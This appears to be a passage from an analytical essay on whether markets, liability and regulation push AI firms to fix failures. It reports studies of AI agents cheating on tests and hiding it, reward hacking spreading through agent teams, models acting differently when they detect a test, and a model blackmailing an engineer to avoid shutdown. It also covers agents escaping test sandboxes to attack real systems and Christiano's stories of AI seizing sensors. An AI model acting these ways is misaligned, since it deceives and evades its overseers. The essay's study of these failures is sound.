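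The tracker could change that, since Gray Swan wants it to help businesses choose models. It also allows a fairer test of publicly naming firms than the face-recognition audits did, because every firm now has a starting score, including those that did badly. If Grok's next version still cheats in half of its runs and sells as well as before, buyers evidently don't care much about cheating. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so firms can't train their models on them.

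### Good scores and harder tests

A low failure rate on ordinary tasks may not carry over to dangerous ones. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on cheating in its cybersecurity tests. It counted an agent as cheating if it went outside the permitted area or did something the rules prohibited. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI calls its figures lower bounds because the language model it used to look for cheating could miss some cases.

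The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a forbidden action and then took it anyway. AISI warned that harm could grow even if the cheating rate stays constant, because a more capable model can find more damaging methods that are harder to detect. A company could therefore halve its models' cheating rate and still release a more dangerous model.

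In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attacked systems outside its assignment more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The attacks were simulated, and AISI had switched off the filters meant to block them. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra got the best score on Gray Swan's test. OpenAI may have fixed much of the problem between the two versions, or the tests may measure different things. We can't tell because nobody has published results for both versions on both tests.

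Some people read a cheating score as a warning about how a model will behave when more is at stake. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes this view, and some evidence supports it. According to InternetUA, Anthropic research from August 2026 found that models which learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. That is a reason to worry about a high score, but it doesn't show that a model with a low score will behave well.

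### Cheating that spreads

Gray Swan ranks models one at a time, but companies increasingly run agents in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what happens when agents can see each other's work. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code failed. Code could pass this test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the fault.

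Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and cheap OpenAI model. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which showed whether the automatic check had accepted it. If the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

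In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated, having learned from the rejected code how to pass.

A developer that tested only single agents would therefore see a mostly solved problem, and its customers would find the failure again when they put the agents in teams. The customers could do something about it themselves, however:

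- **Change the instructions.** With an empty record, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 did.
- **Post warnings.** One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. A warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. But once the check had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.
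- **Start again with a new agent.** On a second problem, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the tasks were programming problems with a planted fault, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat as well. The experiments show how cheating can spread, but they do not measure how often it does in companies.

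### When the model can tell it is a test

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's comparison and cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs. It cheated about 30% of the time on a third test, a benchmark still under development that peralice (2026) describes in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A cheating rate depends on the test as well as the model, so a company that quotes only its best result can make a failure look solved.

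The newest models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. In one scenario, peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor even without the added line, which suggests real progress. But if it can often guess that it is being tested, its scores will overstate how honest it is in ordinary use.

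The post describes a few days' work and calls its results "very tentative". It also shows how hard cheating can be to spot. Fable 5.2 reported numbers that differed from those in its code, but peralice at first thought the automatic grader had flagged it by mistake, because the model's account of its work sounded innocent.

Anthropic has looked for signs of this awareness inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the company's behaviour tests of Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, the model's internal activity suggested that it thought it was being tested and that this had affected a choice it made. Anthropic published these figures but, as cheema points out, did not estimate how much better or worse the model would have behaved without this awareness, which readers of the system card would need to know to correct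 the scores.

### Training on the test and training on reasons

A company that sees a bad test result can train its model on similar cases until the result improves. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied whether such training removes a failure or only hides it. Anthropic had found in 2025 that its Claude 4 models, like other companies' models, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model blackmailed an engineer after learning that the engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair.

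Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas. (A token is a piece of text, often a short word.)

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI in similar dilemmas behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
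| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About as low |

Training on similar dilemmas could nearly eliminate the misbehaviour in the test, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. Training on the advice examples, in which the user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to give good advice, did reduce misbehaviour in those audits, although the examples looked much less like the test. It also used about a twenty-eighth as much text.

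Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it sold, on dilemmas similar to those in the blackmail test. The model almost never resorted to blackmail in that test, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. The training was therefore a patch. Such a patch can leave the company worse off than no fix at all, because the test no longer reveals the problem.

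The advice examples are closer to a repair because they address the probable cause. Kutasov and colleagues think the Claude 4 models misbehaved because nearly all their safety training consisted of ordinary chats, so when a model had to act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned from the internet, including stories about dangerous AI. In another experiment, training on documents about how Claude should behave and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

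Anthropic did this work on a failure that had appeared in fiction and had lost it few if any customers, so market pressure is not the only reason failures get fixed. But Kutasov and colleagues do not claim to have cured reward hacking. They say they do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. To prevent this, a developer has to fix the rewards.

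A later statement from Anthropic is less hopeful. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of examples and reported that some worked surprisingly well, not that a typical attempt would. Anthropic has shown that a repair of this kind is possible, but it still often fixes the problem only in narrow contexts.

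### Who can see the failures

Tests before release can find only the failures that somebody thought to test for, so researchers have to study systems in use to find the rest. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI that five leading companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 as research on safety or reliability. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes issues that arise in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial advice, or invented facts.

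Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have commercial reasons to avoid research that could make their products look bad. That is plausible, but universities, which have no products to protect, did only slightly better, at 6%. Their main problem is probably access to data. The AI Disclosures Project's summary of the study, *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), points out that companies own the records of what users ask and what the systems do. Companies may also study these records without publishing the results, which a count of papers would miss.

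Companies have published more of this work since the study ended. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI took real conversations between users and GPT-5.5, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and counted how many replies broke OpenAI's rules. It predicted, for example, that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. Using real conversations makes the test harder for the model to recognize. But only OpenAI can run this check on ChatGPT, so outsiders must trust its account.

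*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list that an outside evaluator compiled partly from its own tests, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have deceived even a user who looked more closely. None of the agents managed to switch off a monitor or erase the evidence, so someone with access to the logs could have caught every case through routine checks. Many customers don't make such checks, and an agent's own report is less reliable.

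The public learned about the most serious failures of 2026 mainly because companies chose to disclose them. That year, OpenAI, Anthropic and others reported that agents taking cybersecurity tests had left their test environments and attacked other organisations' real systems. Anthropic then raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing its uncertainty after these incidents.

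The European Commission responded by asking Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, The Next Web reported in October. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research, and that these tests were research.

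A fine would make such failures more expensive, but it could also lead other companies to keep quiet about theirs. Regulators avoided this problem with Cruise by fining the company for concealing a crash. The Commission could similarly treat companies that report failures promptly much more leniently than those that don't.

Staff are another source of information about failures. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to how Korbak had communicated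 with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job.

OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A company needs to protect secrets, and an employee can break a reasonable rule for a good cause. Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing the messages. But the three researchers also wrote that they feared the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The statements could have that effect even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. An employee who has found a failure and isn't sure what the rules allow may now choose not to tell METR.

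## Whether the incentives weaken as AI grows more capable

People could recognise most of the failures described so far once they looked. A programmer could see that an agent had deleted a failing test, and a school district could see a car driving past its bus. The harm was also limited enough that people could learn from it and try again. Failures of more capable systems may be harder to recognise and do more harm. Under the repair condition, fixing a failure is worthwhile when qD + S > R + C, and some researchers give reasons to expect the left side to fall and the right side to rise as AI improves. Their arguments mostly concern systems that don't exist yet, so we should state what observations would lead us to reject them.

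### Whether people will still notice failures

John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), agrees that trial and error works in most fields. People try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. His *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) argues that AI could break this process because people will stop seeing what goes wrong.

Wentworth compares training on human feedback to a software executive paying developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers soon write programs that fail without reporting an error. The dashboard looks better, but customers still have the same problems, and new ones build up because nobody sees them. He thinks the training has the same effect because it rewards answers that look good, which removes the faults people notice and favours the ones they overlook. This doesn't require a very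 capable system. Wen and colleagues found it in small models, whose wrong answers became more convincing.

Ordinary correction changes the mix of failures. Suppose a system fails in 100 ways and users notice 90 of them. Each round of fixes removes 90% of the failures users notice and, by luck, 10% of the rest.

| | Noticed | Unnoticed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| After one round | 9 | 9 | 18 |
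| After two rounds | 0.9 | 8.1 | 9 |

The system is much safer, with 91% fewer failures. But the number of failures that users notice has fallen by 99%, and nine in ten of the remaining failures are invisible to them. Training can make this worse by turning noticed failures into unnoticed ones, as it did with the travel assistant that Williams and colleagues trained.

People may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. The design works perfectly, and nobody thinks to ask whether it can easily be turned into a bomb. An AI could warn them, but they might be unable to check the warning. A medieval lord who had never heard of gunpowder might be told by one adviser that a strange powder would explode, and by another that the ritual for making it let people see distant places. He could not tell which adviser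 was right.

His historical example is leaded petrol, which was widely used for decades before its damage to people's brains showed up. The example fits his argument less well than he suggests. Workers making the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and public health experts warned about the exhaust soon afterwards. Companies kept selling leaded petrol for decades, so both the revenue and the difficulty of seeing the harm delayed a correction.

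In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training on human feedback, describes how a whole society could stop noticing failures. Trial and error works best for goals we can measure quickly. We can use it to learn how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would be good for Bob. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects measured goals to crowd out the real ones. A police force, for example, could reduce reported crime by discouraging people from reporting it.

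*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) describes a world in which people fix every AI failure they find. For example, an AI investment adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory's AI colludes with the auditors to report an excellent quarter when the factory had no revenue. In a war game, AI-controlled drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the city's communications so that all seems well.

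None of these failures is hard to fix. People penalise the adviser when a fraud comes to light later, train the factory on corrected accounts and check the city by satellite. These corrections are sensible, like training a shopping assistant on how purchases turned out. But the economy grows too complicated for people to follow, and AI systems take over building the cameras and auditing the auditors. By then people can check only whether anyone has reported trouble, and they have trained the machines to prevent such reports. Eventually the machines seize the sensors, and the reports continue to show no problems.

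Christiano does not present this story as the likely future. In it, alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is still worse than he expects. He places the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these counts. He also thinks the story would be much less frightening if the change took decades instead of a few years, because people would have time to solve the problems.

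The main reply is that AI also makes failures easier to find. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI as an engineering problem. They point out that progress in AI improves both deception and its detection, and that developers can examine a model's internals. Recent tests give this some support. AI graders caught nearly every cheat in one of Vaid's experiments and spotted one in peralice's tests that had looked innocent to a person. But the people who set up these graders already knew what cheating would look like, so the results are little evidence that AI can find failures nobody has thought of.

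As AI grows more capable, its failures will probably be easier to detect in some kinds of work than in others. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. This division also matters for correction, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line even if no human could have found it, but there is no such check for advice on how to run a school system over the next ten years.

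*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) responds directly to Wentworth. It describes an extremely careful laboratory trying to make an AI that accepts correction from people. The laboratory reads the AI's reasoning, sets traps for it and employs a large number of researchers to study its internals. The post roughly estimates the odds of disaster at 25% from a sudden jump in ability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about the goal. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. The post therefore disputes only Wentworth's certainty. It describes building a superintelligence this way as reckless and likely to fail.

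A comment under the post, apparently by Wentworth, matters more for commercial products. It concedes that market feedback can allow a field to overcome this sort of problem if a reasonable share of customers can recognise the faults. Akerlof's account of hidden quality leads to the same condition. The disagreement is then about whether enough customers, helped by AI tools, will be able to judge what they are buying.

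Researchers could test this by planting faults in work beyond the reviewers' own skill, giving the reviewers the best AI tools available, and repeating the test with each new generation of models. If the reviewers caught a growing share of the faults, Wentworth's argument would be much weaker. If they caught a smaller share each time while users' complaints also fell, the optimistic reply would be hard to defend, because the drop in complaints would suggest that people had stopped noticing faults.

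### Harms larger than the firm

A failure that everyone notices may still cost the firm too little, because a firm can't lose more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) calls people and firms "judgment proof" if they can't pay in full what a court says they owe. They take too little care because they won't have to pay for all the harm they might cause. More capable AI makes this problem more important if it raises the largest harm a single failure can do.

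Suppose a company with $20 billion in assets runs AI agents that move money between banks. Removing a fault from these agents would cost it $1 billion a year. The table compares two possible faults that do the same harm on average. If either causes harm, the victims will certainly trace the harm to the company and sue.

| | Common fault | Rare fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm in a year | 50% | 1% |
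| Harm if it happens | $10 billion | $500 billion |
| Average harm per year | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Most the company can lose | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Company's average loss per year | $5 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Does the $1 billion fix pay? | Yes | No |

The company fixes the common fault and leaves the rare one, although society would gain $4 billion a year from either fix. It would fix the rare fault only if it had more than $100 billion to lose. A few of the largest technology companies have that much at stake, but most of the firms that deploy their models do not.

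The usual legal remedies are to require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy liability insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can observe how careful a firm is, and to weaken it if they can't. Full insurance for the rare fault would cost about $5 billion a year. If the insurer could see that the company had made the $1 billion fix, it would charge almost nothing for this risk, so the company would make the fix. If the insurer couldn't tell, the premium would be the same either way, and the company would no longer risk losing its own $20 billion. Either rule can also shut out firms with few assets whose work would have been worth the risk. Probably no insurer would accept a possible loss of $500 billion.

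The size of a failure also affects what anyone can learn from it. If a failure bankrupts a company and half its customers, that company will not release an improved version. Christiano's 2019 essay argues that if firms are good at stopping small failures early, there may be no medium-sized failures to warn people before a very large one. A long record of quick fixes therefore does not rule out a sudden disaster.

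Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody gives an important job to a system that hasn't proved itself in less important ones. They imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. A robot that took the order literally might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would then shut it down and redesign it, and would never trust it with a decision that could destroy a bank. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this requirement a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology. They note that self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round of testing could go beyond the last.

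Driving is strong evidence for this view, since Waymo began small and has a good record. But other organisations have skipped the early steps. Hospitals commonly install tools such as Epic's sepsis program without first testing them on their own patients. Users can also carry over their trust in an old model to a new one. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o more flattering reached ChatGPT's users within about two days, because they were already using the product.

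Good behaviour in small tasks may also be a poor guide to behaviour in large ones. METR found more cheating on long tasks, and peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated less when told it was taking a benchmark. Small tasks would still expose a system that is incompetent or takes orders too literally, but they would be much less likely to expose one that behaves well because it can tell the stakes are low.

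Narayanan and Kapoor name exceptions. An arms race could lead companies to skip the early steps. A deployer could also be so large that it would be "little consolation" to know that poor safety will eventually put it out of business. Their example is an agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes a catastrophic loss of data. They think such concentration of control is a bigger problem than the accident itself, and favour spreading AI among many organisations.

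Two observations would help settle this. Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no rapid adoption of AI in highly consequential tasks when they wrote, and they call the rate of adoption a key thing to watch. If banks, hospitals or power companies hand over critical work to new agents within weeks of their release, the claim that systems must first earn trust will look wrong. Conversely, if insurers begin to sell cover for very large AI losses and charge careful firms much less, the judgment-proof problem will matter less than Shavell's model suggests.

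### Systems that are hard to switch off

When nobody knows how to repair a system, the quickest correction is to withdraw it. This is hard when other work depends on the system, as Arkansas found with its home-care algorithm. C (the cost of the fix) may therefore rise as AI takes on more work, even if the engineering gets easier.

Christiano's stories extend this to whole countries. In the 2019 version, people could protect themselves from a chain of failures only through a large and possibly very expensive effort to depend less on machines. In the 2021 version, they still know how to shut down the automated economy, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. Each country therefore has a reason to keep the system running, even though all of them would like to stop it.

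However, a company can depend on AI in general without depending on one model. If it can move its work to another developer's model over a weekend, it can easily drop a faulty one, and the threat of leaving gives the developer a reason to fix the fault. This works only if the competing models don't share the fault. Drills could test how dependent organizations are. If banks and hospitals regularly switched off their main AI system for a day and coped, that would be strong evidence against the argument from dependence.

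### Models that have no customers

The most capable models may do much of their work before any customer sees them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI already produces most of the code at major AI companies. If a model fails while helping to build its successor, no customer is there to complain and no journalist is there to publicize the failure. Christiano wrote in 2019 that with fast enough progress, the problems he described could occur inside an AI lab instead of across the world.

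The lab is also a user of its own AI, though. An agent that fakes an experiment gives the lab a false result and wastes its computing power, so the lab has a strong reason to fix the problem. OpenAI's July 2026 report describes such a case, in which the company paused its staff's access to a misbehaving model. Outside pressure matters more when a failure harms others, as it did when several companies' agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026.

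Competition also discourages labs from pausing to check their models for faults. Suppose a lab usually needs 90 days of use to discover a subtle fault in a model. If the lab uses the model to help build its successor from the first day, the faulty model will have spent three months writing training code and grading experiments before anyone discovers the fault. Waiting would avoid this, but a rival that did not wait could be three months ahead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) warns that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, which makes losing control of AI more likely.

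Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also describes a pressure in the other direction. He says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Skilled researchers are scarce and can see failures that customers can't, so this could work inside labs where ordinary market pressure does not. But the evidence is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and he accepts that the race to the bottom is "very real".

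The argument about internal use would be weaker if labs repeatedly reported serious failures that no outsider had discovered, and delayed valuable projects to fix them. OpenAI's July report is one example, and its costly pause in September may be another. This evidence would be more convincing if independent evaluators with access to the lab confirmed that it was not leaving out worse cases.

### Whether buyers will demand more reliability

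Buyers may care more about failures as they give AI more independence. A calculation supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that badly controlled AI is bad business. For a chatbot that performs one step at a time, few customers would pay much to cut the rate of serious errors from 1% to 0.1%. But if an agent's job has 100 steps and any serious error ruins it, the same improvement raises the share of jobs completed successfully from 37% to 90%. In the repair condition, autonomy therefore raises S, the sales a firm loses because its product works badly.

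This may be the best reason for optimism, and it applies to a large class of failures, but not to those that the buyer likes or never sees. An agent that wins a contract by misleading the other side, or saves money by wrongly refusing claims, has done what its owner wanted. Greater ability could even increase R in these cases, since a more persuasive sales agent earns more from the same dishonesty. Buyers can come to demand more reliability while also tolerating more harm to others.

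If buyers insist on reliability, developers will probably start to compete on guarantees, for example by offering to pay for the damage when an agent deletes a customer's files. Such offers would also help buyers recognise a good product, as guarantees do in Akerlof's account. If agents become widely used over the next few years and developers still refuse to offer such guarantees, buyers probably have less influence than this argument assumes.

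### Reporting duties and fines

Law can raise q by making companies report failures. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that by November 2025 four jurisdictions had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI: the European Union, California, China and South Korea. Their count is broader than that of Mengesha and colleagues, who recognised only the first two. It includes, for example, China's rule, which requires companies to report "illegal content", which is not the same as an AI incident. California's law, SB 53, requires developers of frontier models to report certain safety and security incidents to the state and creates a channel for reports from the public.

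Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine industries, including nuclear power, medicine and aviation. They found that few reporting systems both help an industry learn and hold firms accountable, because a firm that expects a fine has a reason not to report. American aviation deals with this by separating learning from accountability. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collects voluntary reports on behalf of the aviation regulator. It can guarantee anonymity to people who report and gives them some protection from liability. For AI, a government could require companies to report serious harm to a regulator while a separate body collected confidential reports of near misses.

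Neither channel would reveal a failure that nobody at the company has noticed, so if Wentworth is right about detection, reporting laws will become less useful as AI improves. Regulators can test a reporting law by checking whether the reports describe failures they didn't already know about. If nearly every report follows a news story, the law has done little to raise q.

Fines can raise D, but they work best when imposed before the harm occurs. Suppose the law required the company with the banking agents to fix its rare fault, and set a maximum fine of 3% of turnover, the main limit for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. With a turnover of $40 billion, the company could be fined up to $1.2 billion a year. A fine after a $500 billion disaster would have no effect, since the company would already be bankrupt. But if inspectors caught the violation more than two-thirds of the time,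 the expected fine would exceed $0.8 billion. Added to the $0.2 billion the company already expects to lose, that would make the $1 billion fix worthwhile.

California's penalties are much smaller. SB 53, as enacted in 2025, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which would hardly affect this company's decision. The law does more about models without customers, because it requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

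### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios, adds that a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

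The embedded evaluators and the compulsory wait address the weakest point in the incentives, which is a lab's use of its own models. Evaluators with the same access as employees could see failures that customers will never encounter. The wait would give the lab time to find faults without falling behind rivals bound by the same law. It would not bind competitors in other countries, and Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety. Anthropic has voluntarily begun to work with embedded evaluators. A good test of this arrangement will be whether the evaluators ever delay a model the company wanted to use, and whether the public hears about it.

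Altman and Brockman published their proposal for capability limits on the same day. In effect, it replaces the repair condition, because a company that wanted to exceed a limit would have to prove that its safeguards work, not just calculate that it could afford the expected losses. The proposal needs a reliable measure of capability, and Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objects that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If Kaplan is right, a company's models could become far more capable while their measured perplexity stayed within the limit, which is the gap between measured and real success that Christiano describes.

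David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", a term for companies shaping the rules meant to restrain them, often to keep out competitors. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, attacks Trump for saying that no regulation is needed, but shares the worry about companies' influence and warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Large companies can benefit from costly rules. If an embedded team of evaluators costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 20% for one that takes in $100 million. A wait before each new generation could also protect whichever company is ahead. But the wait and the power to block training would apply to the leading labs first, and a law could exempt small developers. The companies' motives are a good reason for somebody else to write the details, but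 they don't show that the rules would fail. Sacks's charge would be more plausible if the labs lobbied for licences and paperwork while resisting fines, outside access and any delay to their own models, and less plausible if they accepted those provisions once they were in a bill.

Congress may not pass an AI bill for some time. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that the industry's warnings had met political resistance in Washington. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled. Democrats, whose leaders have called for an AI bill, take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but the White House may resist. In his June essay, Amodei described politics as slow. Meanwhile, companies will release several more generations of models.

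Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think AI will be transformative, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they expect the speed of human and organisational change, more than AI's abilities, to determine how quickly its effects arrive. They want governments to reform institutions now and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Resilience reduces the harm from a failure whether or not the deployer fixes it. If banks could halt and reverse suspicious transfers within an hour, the fault in the banking agents might do $5 billion of damage instead of $500 billion. The company could then afford to pay for the damage, and everyone would have a chance to learn from the failure.

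Reforming the institutions that use AI depends on those institutions having time to adapt. The agents that broke into other organisations' systems did so during tests, before any bank or hospital had decided to adopt them, so slow adoption would not have protected the victims. If most serious harm continues to come from adopted products, such reform may be enough, but if more of it starts to come from inside the labs, governments will need to oversee the labs directly.
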